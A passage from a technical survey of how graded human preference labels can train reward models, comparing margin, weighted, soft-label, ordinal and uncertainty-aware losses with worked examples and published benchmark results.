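| Loss | All raters: A slightly better | 75% choose A, all grades "slightly" | 75% choose A, all grades "much" | Two raters: A slightly better. One rater: B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no limit | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Margin | no limit | 1.78 | 3.70 | 1.03 |
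| Weight | no limit | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Soft label | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The last column resembles the earlier case of two laypeople who lean towards one dose and a pharmacist who is certain of the other. Only the weighted loss ranks the pharmacist's dose higher, because that dose has a total weight of 3 and the other has 2. When the weights are proportional to the grades, the weighted gap always has the same direction as the average signed grade. A margin can't produce this result because one label's pull never exceeds 1, however large the margin, so two mild preferences outweigh a strong one.

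The same arithmetic applies when different pairs have opposite effects on how the model scores one feature. Suppose the longer answer is slightly better in 60 pairs, the shorter answer is much better in 30, and the model can use only length to score answers. Under the plain loss, the model scores long answers 0.69 higher than short ones. Under the weighted loss, it scores short answers 0.41 higher.

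The loss in the soft-label row can discount a preference twice. Suppose 75% of raters choose A, and every rater grades their choice "slightly better". The average label is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Disagreement between raters alone lowers the reward gap from infinity to 1.10, and the grade lowers it again to 0.51. A developer with many labels per pair should use either the vote share or a probability based on the grade, but not both.

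A margin uses the grade as a distance, a soft label uses it as a certainty, and a weight uses it as importance. Distance and certainty match only if noise is constant. In that case, a developer who wants reward gaps of 3, 2 and 1 can use soft labels of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, which are close to the first three values that Afsharrad and colleagues give. If noise varies, the two can differ. In the typo example, a soft label of 0.75 holds the reward gap at 1.10, which suits the small flaw but not the near-certain preference.

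### Ordinal regression with learned cutpoints

Margins, weights and soft labels all require someone to pick numbers for the grades. Ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories such as star ratings, estimates the numbers from the data. The version that Afsharrad and colleagues adapt to reward models is the rater model from the previous section, but with the same cutpoints and reliability for everyone:

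P(grade k or higher) = σ(g − c_k)

The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the rater gave. Training adjusts the cutpoints c_k together with the rewards.

Let the cutpoints for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" be 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with mirror images on B's side. The model then predicts these grades:

| Grade | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 8% | 18% | 62% |
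| A better | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| About equal | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| B better, at any level | 38% | 18% | 3% |

If a rater says "slightly better", the ordinal loss is lowest at a gap of 1, midway between the two cutpoints. It rises from 1.41 there to 2.24 at a gap of 3, so training shrinks a gap that is too large. For "better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 2. "Much better" has no upper cutpoint, so its gap can grow without limit, and its loss is exactly a margin loss with a margin of 2.5.

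The model assumes the same noise scale for all pairs. How much harm this does depends on what the grades mean. The next table shows the gap each loss would learn from unlimited labels for three pairs with different true leads and noise. The plain loss uses forced choices, and the ordinal loss uses the cutpoints above and assumes a noise scale of 1.

| True lead | Noise scale | Plain loss | Ordinal loss, raters grade by size | Ordinal loss, raters grade by confidence |
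|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Raters who grade by size keep their cutpoints fixed, so the lead can be estimated from their typical grade even when the model's noise assumption is wrong. The estimate is too low for the noisiest pair because the scale is capped, so impressions of 3 and 10 both count as "much better". Raters who grade by confidence and know their own noise move their cutpoints with it, so the ordinal loss extracts no more information than the plain loss. The grades therefore still need to be audited for what they measure when this loss is used. A loss with a learned noise scale, covered in the next section, can loosen the assumption of constant noise.

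Learning the cutpoints can also make the rewards and cutpoints grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once the model sorts every training pair into the right grade, multiplying all the rewards and cutpoints by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. To prevent this growth, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cutpoints. They found that penalty weights between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The penalty also affects the size of the rewards, so reward gaps from models trained with different penalties aren't directly comparable.

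In the experiments, cutpoints that mirror each other for A and B usually did better than cutpoints that can differ between the two sides. That is unsurprising if the order of the responses is arbitrary, but a developer who has found a position bias may want to let the cutpoints differ.

### Models for ties

If the scale has a middle level for "about equal", ordinal regression also models ties. Merging all the grades on each side leaves three outcomes and one cutpoint c. A wins with probability σ(g − c), B wins with probability σ(−g − c), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published this model in 1967.

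The margin loss can also be interpreted as the loss for a win in the Rao–Kupper model, −log σ(g − c), where c is the margin. Training with margins on data without ties therefore resembles fitting a tie model after deleting the ties. Under this model, a margin of 1 implies that 46% of raters would declare a tie when the gap g is zero.

R. R. Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which the probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are in the proportions

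e^(g/2) : ν : e^(−g/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is e^g whatever ν is, so a developer can drop the ties and still recover the gap with the plain loss. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. With a gap of 1 and a cutpoint of 0.5, 62% of raters choose A, 18% choose B and 20% declare a tie. Among those who choose, 77% prefer A, so the plain loss learns a gap of 1.23.

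Developers can also keep ties as soft labels of 0.5, which count each tie as half a win for each side. If raters follow Davidson's model with a gap of 1 and a ν of 1, this lowers the learned gap to 0.66. All these methods assume that a tie means equal quality, so none of them fits ties that mean "I can't tell".

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* against using Rao–Kupper for reward models because it adds a parameter that someone must tune, it handles only three levels, and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Ordinal regression with learned cutpoints largely addresses the first two objections.

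### Grades as a share of the population

Liu and colleagues prefer soft labels, but they define them by how many people agree. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response, and training on a label of 0.75. Their central assumption is that raters' average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80% and the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when 60% of raters answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5.

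Under this assumption, graded labels provably never do worse than binary ones on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. But raters who grade by the size of the difference violate the assumption when they call the answer without the typo "slightly better", even though nearly everyone prefers it.

The experiments don't test whether people meet the assumption, because all the labels came from a large reward model's scores. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners.

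| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level to the labels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, exact probabilities beat binary labels by about half a point or less.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. With 25 to 75% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but RewardBench accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. When all the pairs were ties, the models did no better than guessing, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

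*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which can come from raters' votes or AI scores instead of a grade. A vote share measures agreement directly, so there is no need to guess what "slightly better" means.

### Comparisons on human labels

Meta's tests for Llama 2 found a small benefit from margins. The helpfulness model's average accuracy was 62.5% without margins, 63.0% with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and 62.9% with large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on pairs with the weakest preference. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for reinforcement learning. Meta had dropped the margin by Llama 3.

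*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found a similarly slight improvement from margins on ambiguous pairs. Soft labels didn't help the model distinguish similar responses, but they reduced how much it learned from incorrect and ambiguous labels. The formulas predict this, since a soft label limits the reward gap and a margin widens it.

Wang and colleagues compared three losses on HelpSteer2-Preference using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained with each loss twice, starting once from an ordinary language model and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

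| Loss | RewardBench, from a language model | RewardBench, from a ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss scored higher both times, but only by about a point. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates per loss and up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score. Selecting checkpoints by their test scores makes such small differences less trustworthy. Filtering the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Keeping the pairs with widely spread grades, rather than filtering them out, lowered the best weighted model's score from 93.7 to 92.7.

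The advantage didn't clearly carry over to language models trained directly on the preferences. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and weighted versions of direct preference optimisation scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of about 3 points either way.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weighted loss's success partly to its heavier penalty for mistakes. If raters say "much better" and the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. They worry that the high margin loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from it. This worry is misplaced for that pair alone, because the margin loss pushes the model to widen the gap in the right direction, but widening it could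 make predictions on other pairs worse.

They also argue that weighting protects against labelling errors, which are more common among slight preferences. That benefit would depend on grades indicating how reliable a label is, whereas the benefit of giving serious differences more influence depends on grades measuring how large the difference is. Either could explain a higher score for the weighted loss, so the score can't show what the grades measured.

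### How ordinal regression performed

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench scores, with mirrored cutpoints for the ordinal loss.

| Data and model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
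| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

The ordinal loss came first in three of the six settings, and in four on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. It averaged 78.5 over the six rows above, against 76.8 for weights, 75.4 for margins and 73.8 for soft labels. The comparison omits the plain loss, so it can't show how much the grades helped.

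Each result also comes from a single random seed, and another of their experiments suggests how much scores can vary. They randomly moved some of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one level and retrained the Llama model. Moving three-quarters of the grades lowered the RewardBench average from 84.3 to 80.8, but moving all of them gave 84.6. Adding more noise to the labels shouldn't improve the model, so differences of three or four points between losses could be due to chance.

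Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this robustness to cutpoints that absorb systematic biases. But half the changes were upward and half were downward, so there was little systematic bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that the exact level contributed little to the benchmark score, and direction and approximate strength were enough.

The plain loss does appear in a comparison of mistakes on RewardBench, where the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282. In the pairs it got wrong, the plain model scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in severity, but these are raw reward gaps. The plain loss lets rewards keep growing, while the ordinal model's penalty on cutpoints keeps its rewards small. Halving all of a model's rewards would halve the average size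 of its errors without correcting any of them. A fair comparison would first divide each model's gaps by their typical size.

The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The paper's main text reports about 55% and 85%, but for HelpSteer3 validation data. On its HelpSteer2 training pairs the model reached 60.2% and 95.7%, so much of what it learned about grades didn't generalise.

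These numbers can be compared with those of a model that always answers "about equal". Wang and colleagues report that 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference have an overall grade of zero and another 33% have a slight preference, so this model would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cutpoints to already trained margin, weighted and soft-label models. At best, these models predicted the exact level for 16.1% of pairs and came within one level for 48.7%, which is worse than always guessing the same level. They conclude that the cutpoints and rewards have to be trained together. But they fitted the added cutpoints to the training pairs, where a model's reward gaps can be much larger than on new pairs. Fitting them to a separate set of held-out pairs would be a fairer test, and would take little extra work for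 a developer who already has a reward model.

### Weighting AI-made labels by confidence

When a language model supplies the labels, its own score gap offers a ready-made confidence figure. The method in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains a small model on some human comparisons, has it label the rest, and multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = 2 × σ(small model's gap) − 1

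The weight is 0.98 for a gap of 4.6 and 0.10 for a gap of 0.2. If σ(gap) is the confidence c, the weight is 2c − 1. A careful rater reporting an expected difference multiplies the size of the difference by this same factor. Weighting keeps every pair, unlike the filter described earlier, which kept the most confident 30% of labels.

The paper reports that weighting with human labels for 20% of the data beat ordinary training on all the human labels. Each result comes from a single run. The experiments trained language models and did not test the effect on reward models.

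The paper calls the weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but calibration also requires the small model to be right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Weighting, like filtering, would neglect the contradictory doses.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger margin to pairs that the model already separates widely, which it calls high-confidence pairs, and a smaller margin to the rest. In the paper's example, advice to go hiking (reward 0.9) and advice to stretch (0.8) form an ambiguous pair, while advice to share worries with friends or family (0.8) and advice to get drunk (0.1) form an unambiguous one. By this standard the typo would be ambiguous, even though raters are almost certain about it.

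They also present a theorem that links their margins to soft labels. It matches the values of the two losses at a given reward gap, but the losses change training in opposite directions, so margins and soft labels are not interchangeable. At a gap of 2, a margin of 0.5 and a soft label of 0.96 both give a loss of 0.20, but the margin raises the pull towards a wider gap from 0.12 to 0.18, while the soft label lowers it to 0.08.

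### Matching the loss to the audit

No loss performs best in every published comparison, so the audit of what the grades measure is a better guide than a benchmark ranking. Developers can check whether the grades help by comparing their chosen loss with the plain loss, trained on the same data with several random seeds.

If the grades record confidence, the audit can also supply the soft labels. Suppose raters repeat 82% of their "much better" choices and 58% of their "slightly better" ones. The formula for repeated choices given earlier converts these rates to labels of 0.9 and 0.7. This assumes that pairs at the same level are about equally hard and that raters don't remember their answers. On factual prompts, agreement with an expert is a better source of labels, because raters can repeat a mistake consistently.

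Developers who asked about size and confidence separately can use the confidence answer to set a soft label and the size answer to set a weight. The contradictory doses example then gets a label near 0.55 and a large weight, while the typo example gets a label near 0.99 and a small weight. The resulting reward gaps still represent confidence, so a developer who needs them to measure intensity should train on the size answers with an ordinal loss.

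| What the audit showed | Loss to use | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Grades predict neither consistency nor severity | Plain | Use directions only |
| Grades follow confidence, not size | Soft label | Set each level to its measured reliability |
| Grades follow size, and raters use similar cutpoints | Ordinal | Learn one set of cutpoints |
| Grades follow size, but raters' cutpoints differ | Ordinal, or a ranking loss | Learn cutpoints for each rater, or rank pairs within each rater |
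| Grades follow the expected difference, or the audit is unclear | Weighted | Use modest weights and don't interpret the gaps as sizes |
| Separate answers give size and confidence | Soft label with a weight | Take the label from confidence and the weight from size |

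## Giving a reward model separate outputs for value and uncertainty

All the losses in the previous section train a single score per response, which can't separate the size of a difference from the noise in judging it. Several research groups have added a second output for the noise. Graded labels can train this output, but only if raters use the grades consistently.

### A model with a location and a scale

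The ordinal regression described earlier fixes the noise scale at 1 for every pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a version in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

P(grade k or higher) = σ((reward gap − c_k) / q)

Suppose raters use four grades, none of them a tie, with cutpoints at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The table shows the grades the model predicts for two pairs.

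| Grade | Gap of 1, scale of 0.5 | Gap of 4, scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 27% | 78% |
| A slightly better | 61% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 6% |
| B much better | 1% | 6% |

In both pairs 88% of raters prefer A, so distinguishing the pairs requires the grades as well as the directions. The log-odds of choosing A are gap / q, which is 2 for both pairs. The log-odds of the grade "A much better" are (gap − 1.5) / q, which is −1 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. Subtracting these from the log-odds of choosing A leaves 1.5 / q, which is 3 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, so the noise scales q are 0.5 and 2. Multiplying each noise scale by 2, the log-odds of choosing A, gives gaps of 1 and 4.

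The cutpoint of 1.5 sets the unit of measurement, which ungraded choices leave undefined. Four grades also give three independent shares, and the model has only two unknowns, so one share is left to test it. If 5% of raters said "B much better" about the first pair, where the model predicts under 1%, the model would be wrong about either the shape of the noise or the position of the cutpoints.

This calculation needs many ratings. With 100 ratings per pair, the standard error of the estimated scale is about 11% of the true scale for the first pair and 24% for the second. With five ratings, the standard errors are roughly 50% and 100%. Most preference datasets have five ratings per pair or fewer, so a developer has to train a network that predicts the scale from the text and pools evidence from similar pairs.

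### Cutpoints that move

Suppose raters lower their standards on some prompts and put the outer cutpoints at −0.375 and 0.375. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 0.5 then produces exactly the percentages in the right-hand column. A developer who assumes the cutpoints are still at 1.5 will overestimate both the gap and the noise by a factor of four. Khorasani and colleagues note that if cutpoints vary freely between prompts, they can absorb changes in the noise scale. Raters who grade by confidence cause the same problem, because they move their cutpoints in proportion to the noise.

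Differences between raters also distort the estimates. Suppose half the raters of the first pair put their outer cutpoints at ±0.5 and the other half at ±2.5. Together they choose "A much better" 39% of the time. A developer who assumes outer cutpoints of ±1.5 for everyone would calculate a noise scale of 0.61 instead of 0.5 and a gap of 1.22 instead of 1. Estimating each rater's cutpoints, as described earlier, corrects this if the raters have graded some of the same pairs.

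Filtering causes a further bias. Nvidia removes most dissenting grades from its HelpSteer preference data before release, so a model fitted to the remaining grades would underestimate the noise.

### The mean-and-variance reward model

*Diverging Preferences* applies a similar idea to whole datasets. Its reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. As in Thurstone's law, the difference between responses A and B follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B. The spread of that distribution depends on both standard deviations and on the correlation ρ between the two judgements. During training, ρ equals the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

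Fixed cutpoints turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The boundaries for B mirror these. The table shows the predicted labels when A's mean is 1 higher than B's and ρ is zero.

| Label | Both standard deviations 0.5 | Both standard deviations 2 |
|---|---|---|
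| A significantly better | 24% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 52% | 14% |
| Tie | 22% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 19% |

The training target is the distribution of the raters' labels. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the actual ones and grows as they move apart. Suppose two of four raters significantly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one significantly prefers B. The loss is about 1.96 for the predictions in the middle column and 0.29 for those on the right, so training raises the standard deviations. To avoid predicted probabilities of zero, the researchers add 0.05 to each one and rescale.

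The cutpoints of 0.5 and 1.5 set the model's unit, but they are the same for all raters. The 189 people who labelled MultiPref surely didn't all place the boundary between "slightly" and "significantly" at the same point. The labels for one pair can determine at most the spread of the difference between the two responses, so the network has to generalise from other pairs to identify which response is divisive.

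### How well it finds disputed pairs

The researchers tested whether the model could identify disputed pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. For each pair, they took the distance between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result marked the pair as probably disputed. They evaluated this method with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a lower result than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

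| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method, directions only | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, trained on grades | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Distribution over helpfulness scores | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

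Training on grades gives the model a modest ability to detect disputes and does not reduce its accuracy. For example, a developer with 1,000 MultiPref pairs, about 110 of them strongly disputed, could send more raters the 100 pairs that the model scores as most likely to be disputed. If the scores for disputed and undisputed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 20 of those 100 pairs will be disputed, compared with 11 in a random selection. The estimates are also imprecise because each test set had only 500 pairs. If disputes are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, rough 95% intervals run from 0.53 to 0.70 for MultiPref and from 0.51 to 0.65 for HelpSteer2.

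The earlier method is a natural comparison because it ignores ties and levels. But it also treats the two responses as uncorrelated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the grades. The earlier method's AUROC on HelpSteer2 is only 0.009 lower.

The last model in the table predicts the distribution of individual raters' helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. The researchers applied it to WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts that the model ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and 8 were ambiguous. Without a similar count for ordinary prompts, it is hard to say how much the ranking helped.

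Fang and colleagues also train a reward model to output a mean and a variance, but they fix the unit with the two quality thresholds described earlier. They derive the threshold labels from another scorer's ratings, so a given response always gets the same two labels. To the extent that the learned variance depends on those labels, it reflects how hard the scorer's ratings are to predict from the text, which can differ from how much people's ratings vary.

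### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues use a noise scale to improve training, in a version of direct preference optimisation. The reward of a response is how much more likely the trained language model makes it than the original model did, on a logarithmic scale. They try two positions for the margin, which rises with the grade:

advantage-only score = gap / q − margin

whole-residual score = (gap − margin) / q

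The loss is −log σ(score). In the advantage-only form, the margin is a number of noise units, so a noisier prompt needs a larger gap to reach a positive score. In the whole-residual form, the margin is in reward units and the required gap stays the same. With a margin of 2:

| | Scale of 0.5 | Scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed, advantage-only | 1 | 4 |
| Gap needed, whole-residual | 2 | 2 |
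| Strength of the pull at that gap, either form | 1 | 0.25 |

The choice between the advantage-only and whole-residual forms depends on what the grades measure. The advantage-only form fits if raters say "much better" when the difference is large compared with their own noise, and the whole-residual form fits if they say it when the difference is above a fixed size. Neither form was consistently better in the experiments. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the whole-residual form beat ordinary direct preference optimisation slightly more often than the advantage-only form did on one set of prompts (58.8% against 58.3%) and slightly less often on another (55.9% against 56.9%).

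Few prompts have enough comparisons for a separate estimate of their scale, since known margins rarely determine it. Khorasani and colleagues therefore pool the data in five steps.

1. Split the training prompts into five groups.
2. Train five pilot language models, each on four of the groups, with margins and a constant scale of 1.
3. Use each pilot to compute the reward gaps for the group it didn't train on.
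4. Train one small network to predict q from features of the prompt, so that the whole-residual loss on these gaps is as low as possible. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1, and a penalty discourages values far from 1.
5. Freeze the network and train the final language model with its scales.

An earlier attempt to learn the scale and the language model together failed. Most gaps were smaller than their margins, and a larger q lowers the loss in those cases, so q ended up close to its upper limit of 2 for nearly every prompt.

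The best results came from the whole-residual form with each response's reward divided by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, and another reward model as judge, the learned scale beat a constant scale on 57.7% of 800 prompts, counting ties as half (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in training, because each version used a single seed. Without length normalisation, the learned scale hardly helped at this size. The two forms beat ordinary direct preference optimisation on 53.3% and 55.8% of the same prompts, and a constant scale with margins beat it on 54.8%.

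### Whether the fitted scale is rater noise

Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may reflect unclear prompts, difficult tasks or errors in the pilots that have no clear interpretation, rather than rater noise. The formula supports this warning, because the scale depends on whether the pilots' gaps fall short of the margin or exceed it, and not directly on how much raters vary. If a pilot's gap is always 1 and the margin is always 2, the loss is 2.13 with a scale of 0.5 and 0.97 with a scale of 2, so fitting favours the larger scale even though nothing varies. If the gap is always 3, fitting favours the smaller scale.

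The paper gives two more examples. Two prompts on which the pilots exceed the margin by the same amount can still get different scales, because the network can lower one scale and raise the other while keeping the required geometric mean of 1. Prompts whose responses vary more in length can also get larger scales, which is one reason for dividing by length.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained networks on pairs from HelpSteer3 to predict how widely raters' grades for each pair were spread. On held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread when the network was given the prompt, and 0.027 when it was also given the responses. Nvidia's filter had already removed much of the disagreement, so there was little left to predict. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the prompt network's scales still won 54.4% of 800 comparisons against ordinary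 direct preference optimisation, while one trained with constant-scale margins won 50.6%. A scale can evidently improve training without measuring noise. A developer could look for the source of the benefit by shuffling the fitted scales between prompts and training again.

The network is used only during training, so users of the final model never see the scale. A developer who wants uncertainty estimates for new responses needs one of the other designs.

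### Temperatures for groups and distributions over ratings

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) give a separate noise scale, which they call a temperature, to each group of labels that reflect the same human value. If a label belongs to several groups, the model divides the reward gap by the average of those groups' temperatures.

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, this model chose the preferred response 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a baseline trained on majority labels. Its probabilities were also better calibrated. The ideal slope for a line fitted to observed frequency against predicted probability is 1, and the average across groups was 1.00 for this model and 1.13 for the baseline.

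Good calibration doesn't make the temperature a measure of noise. The rewards in this model also depend on the group, so doubling a group's rewards and its temperature would leave every prediction unchanged. If all groups had to share the same rewards, the ratio between their temperatures would be identifiable. The earlier example's log-odds of 2 for nurses and 0.5 for other raters on the same pair would then imply that the other raters' noise scale was four times as large. But this assumes that the groups want the same things, and the model includes value groups because they may not.

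*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the reward model's single score with a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The model reads a prompt and a response, and its next-word probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 form the distribution. The probability of preferring response A to response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. According to the paper, a wide distribution can indicate low model confidence, an ambiguous comparison or disagreement between annotators.

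Labels that record only which response a rater preferred can't determine that width. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and the model always rates A at 5. It could rate B at 4 or 6 with equal probability, or at 1 or 9 with equal probability. Both distributions give each response a 50% chance of winning, so they have the same loss, but the standard deviation of B's rating is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

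The paper's second training method adds the labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which tie a response to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. With these labels, the average difference between the predicted probabilities of the three levels and their observed frequencies fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The labels make the position of the distribution easier to interpret, but its width can still come from any of the three sources.

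### Doubt, disagreement and ignorance

A reward model's uncertainty can come from a single rater's doubt, from disagreement between raters, or from having too little training data to predict what raters would say. Each can occur without the others. Researchers often call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the labels aleatoric.

| Example | Each rater's doubt | Spread between raters | Model's ignorance |
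|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory doses, judged by people without medical training | high | high | low, if the training data has many such pairs |
| A long and a short answer about gift jewellery | low | high | low, if the training data has many such pairs |
| A plain error in a language absent from the training data | low | low | high |

A mean-and-variance model trained on one label from each rater combines the first two columns. Separating them requires the confidence questions or repeated pairs described earlier. More labels would give more precise estimates of doubt and disagreement but wouldn't reduce either. If the added labels are on similar pairs, they should also reduce the model's ignorance.

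The usual way to estimate ignorance is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points, the order of their training data or the examples they see. The models should agree where the data settles the answer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, turns the spread of an ensemble's scores into an interval around each reward. If A's reward is between 1.5 and 2.5 and B's is between 0.7 and 1.3, the gap is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the probability of preferring A is between 55% and 86%. In the paper's comparison, the reward model's size and the model it was trained from affected the results more than other design choices.

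An ensemble has to compare its models on the difference between two responses' scores, because Bradley–Terry training does not fix a zero point for each prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models were trained on the same data, the variance of their scores for the same response was typically above 3. But if one model scored both responses to a prompt 4 points higher than another, the two would still agree on the preference. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* limit such shifts with a penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero.

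*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* did compare reward gaps. It trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps for each pair. It calls the mean "preference strength", but this is an average of ordinary Bradley–Terry gaps, so the preferences in the typo and dangerous-dose examples could be equally "strong".

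The paper checks the measure against labels from GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest mean, 54.4% of those with a mean near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest mean, where the models preferred the rejected response. This is good evidence that the mean can be used to find doubtful labels. Reversing the labels with the lowest means also improved accuracy on the validation set. But the same rule could reverse the label of a lone pharmacist who disagreed with a crowd.

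The standard deviation provides information that the mean does not. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. The mean gap is almost exactly zero and the standard deviation is 0.22, so all ten models score the two responses about equally. The uncertainty across models is low, even though raters may well be unsure or divided about the pair. In another example, a user asks for a singer's home address and one response refuses. The mean gap is 9.16 and the standard deviation is higher, at 0.99.

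The larger figure for the second pair may not reflect greater uncertainty. Standard deviations were highest for pairs with very positive or very negative means, which the paper attributes partly to simple patterns in the data. Differences in scale between the models' rewards could also contribute. If ten models' rewards differed only in scale, by about a tenth, a gap of 9 would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 and a gap of zero would have none. Dividing each model's gaps by their typical size before comparing them would remove this effect.

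A developer can estimate both model uncertainty and the spread in raters' judgements by training an ensemble of models that each predict a mean and a variance. The average of the predicted variances estimates the spread, and the variance of the predicted means estimates model uncertainty. If three models predict gaps of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 4, the spread contributes 4 and model uncertainty only 0.67, so more training data would do little to make individual labels predictable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly measures disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement between annotators separately, then uses both to lower the scores of uncertain actions. It assumes that these uncertainties limit how wrong the reward can be. An answer that stated a wrong dose confidently enough to deceive every rater would break that assumption,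 because the raters and the models would all agree.

If raters have answered separate questions about the size of their preference and their confidence in it, a developer can train one output on each answer. The model then doesn't have to infer both quantities from one grade, and the size output can measure intensity even when the noise varies, as long as raters share a scale. Neither output would measure the model's own uncertainty, so the developer would still need an ensemble for unfamiliar prompts.

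## Checking what the trained model's reward gaps mean

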